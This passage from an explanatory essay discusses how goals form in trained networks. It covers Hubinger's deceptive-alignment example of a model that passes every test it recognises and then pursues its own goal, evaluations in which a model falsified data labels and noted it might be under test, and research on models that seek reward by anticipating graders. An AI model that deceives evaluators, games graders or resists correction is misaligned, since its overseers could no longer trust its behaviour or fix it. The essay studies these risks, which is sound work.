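In the AXRP interview, Hubinger replied that behavioral approaches face "a problem of unidentifiability". For example, the agent that seeks doors and the agent that seeks red objects look the same throughout training. More training does not remove the difficulty, because even a model that is corrected after every new input has to respond before the correction arrives, and one sufficiently bad response could be impossible to undo.

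The most difficult case is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In Hubinger's example, a model's objective is to reach a green arrow, but it infers that training rewards it for reaching the end of a maze. Its best strategy is to go to the end while training could still change it and pursue the arrow afterward, so such a model would pass every test it identified as a test.

Developers already face a milder form of this problem. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarizes evaluations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo, which had only three days for the tests, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

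Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into the model through fine-tuning partly to avoid this problem, since a capable model might treat a grader's preference in its prompt as a trap. But their method cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases graders to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training. To separate two of them by changing beliefs, researchers have to think of both and find a belief that would make them lead to different actions.

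The behavioral approach also depends partly on internal structure. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about it. This excludes a model that earns high rewards through good habits, with no concept of reward. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has internal representations that distinguish environments by how easy they are to cheat in. When Anthropic steered the model against its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. Like the chess and Sokoban studies, this experiment intervened on a network's internals, but it targeted the model's goals rather than how it searches.

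### What varied training favors

The 2019 argument that varied tasks encourage learned search resembles a recent argument about reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

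Suppose a training run has 1,000 episodes spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be useful in about 100 episodes. With 100 environments, it can be useful in only about 10. A strategy that works in every environment can be useful in all 1,000 episodes either way, so its advantage over the trick grows with the number of environments.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives this idea a rough scaling law. Reward-seeking can be very unlikely at the start of training and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. On a log-log plot of initial probability against variety, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in initial probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor. For example, if doubling the variety makes up for a tenfold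 drop, quadrupling it makes up for a hundredfold drop.

However, the two arguments support different predictions. The 2019 argument is a reason to expect a certain type of algorithm, whatever its objective. The 2026 argument is a reason to expect a network to seek reward, which it could do by searching through plans or by following rules of thumb about what graders like.

The new prediction also qualifies the lesson of CoinRun. Variety helped there because moving the coin away from the end of the level made an agent with the wrong goal lose reward. New environments can't expose a model whose goal is reward itself in this way. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well on whatever training environments developers add, so training cannot penalize it. Variety may therefore eliminate many specific wrong goals while strengthening the general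 goal of getting reward. The trend in o3 is consistent with the prediction but does not test it, because the later versions had received more training rather than more varied training.

### Where the disagreement lies

Some of the dispute is only about words, since the definitions classify the same systems differently.

| System | 2019 definition | Objective can be replaced separately | Flint's definition |
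|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer that takes a gradient step | On a loose reading | No | No |
| Sokoban network | On a loose reading | Not shown | Yes, within the game |
| CoinRun agent | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, toward the end of the level |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the game |

Other differences would remain even if everyone used the same terms. One is whether a network needs search to pursue a goal coherently, which the 2019 paper left open in a footnote. The CoinRun agent went consistently to the wrong place, and there is no evidence that it searched, but the levels required little flexibility. If the only route to the end of a level began by going left, an agent with a habit of running right would get stuck, while one that could plan its way to the end would go left. If networks kept pursuing the wrong goal even when reaching it required unfamiliar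 means, and researchers found no search inside them, the case for treating search as central would be much weaker.

People also disagree about whether an objective has to be about the world, partly because they want to know different things. The regression experiments can help answer whether gradient descent can produce another optimization algorithm. But they provide almost no evidence about networks that choose actions by predicting their consequences, which is the evidence needed to judge whether gradient descent will produce a system that resists correction.

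The hardest disagreement is about whether an objective must be separable from the procedure that serves it. On AXRP, Hubinger described a model that chooses from a large space of options by some criterion and said "that criterion has become an objective of sorts". By this standard, the strength of a route in the Sokoban network could count as an objective, though those who require a replaceable target would disagree.

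This disagreement has practical consequences. If a network's objective is separable from its optimization procedure, a developer might be able to locate, read and replace it, but a small change during further training might also redirect all of the network's abilities toward a different goal. If the two are entangled, the network is probably limited to a narrower range of goals, and correcting a bad one would mean retraining much of what the network can do.
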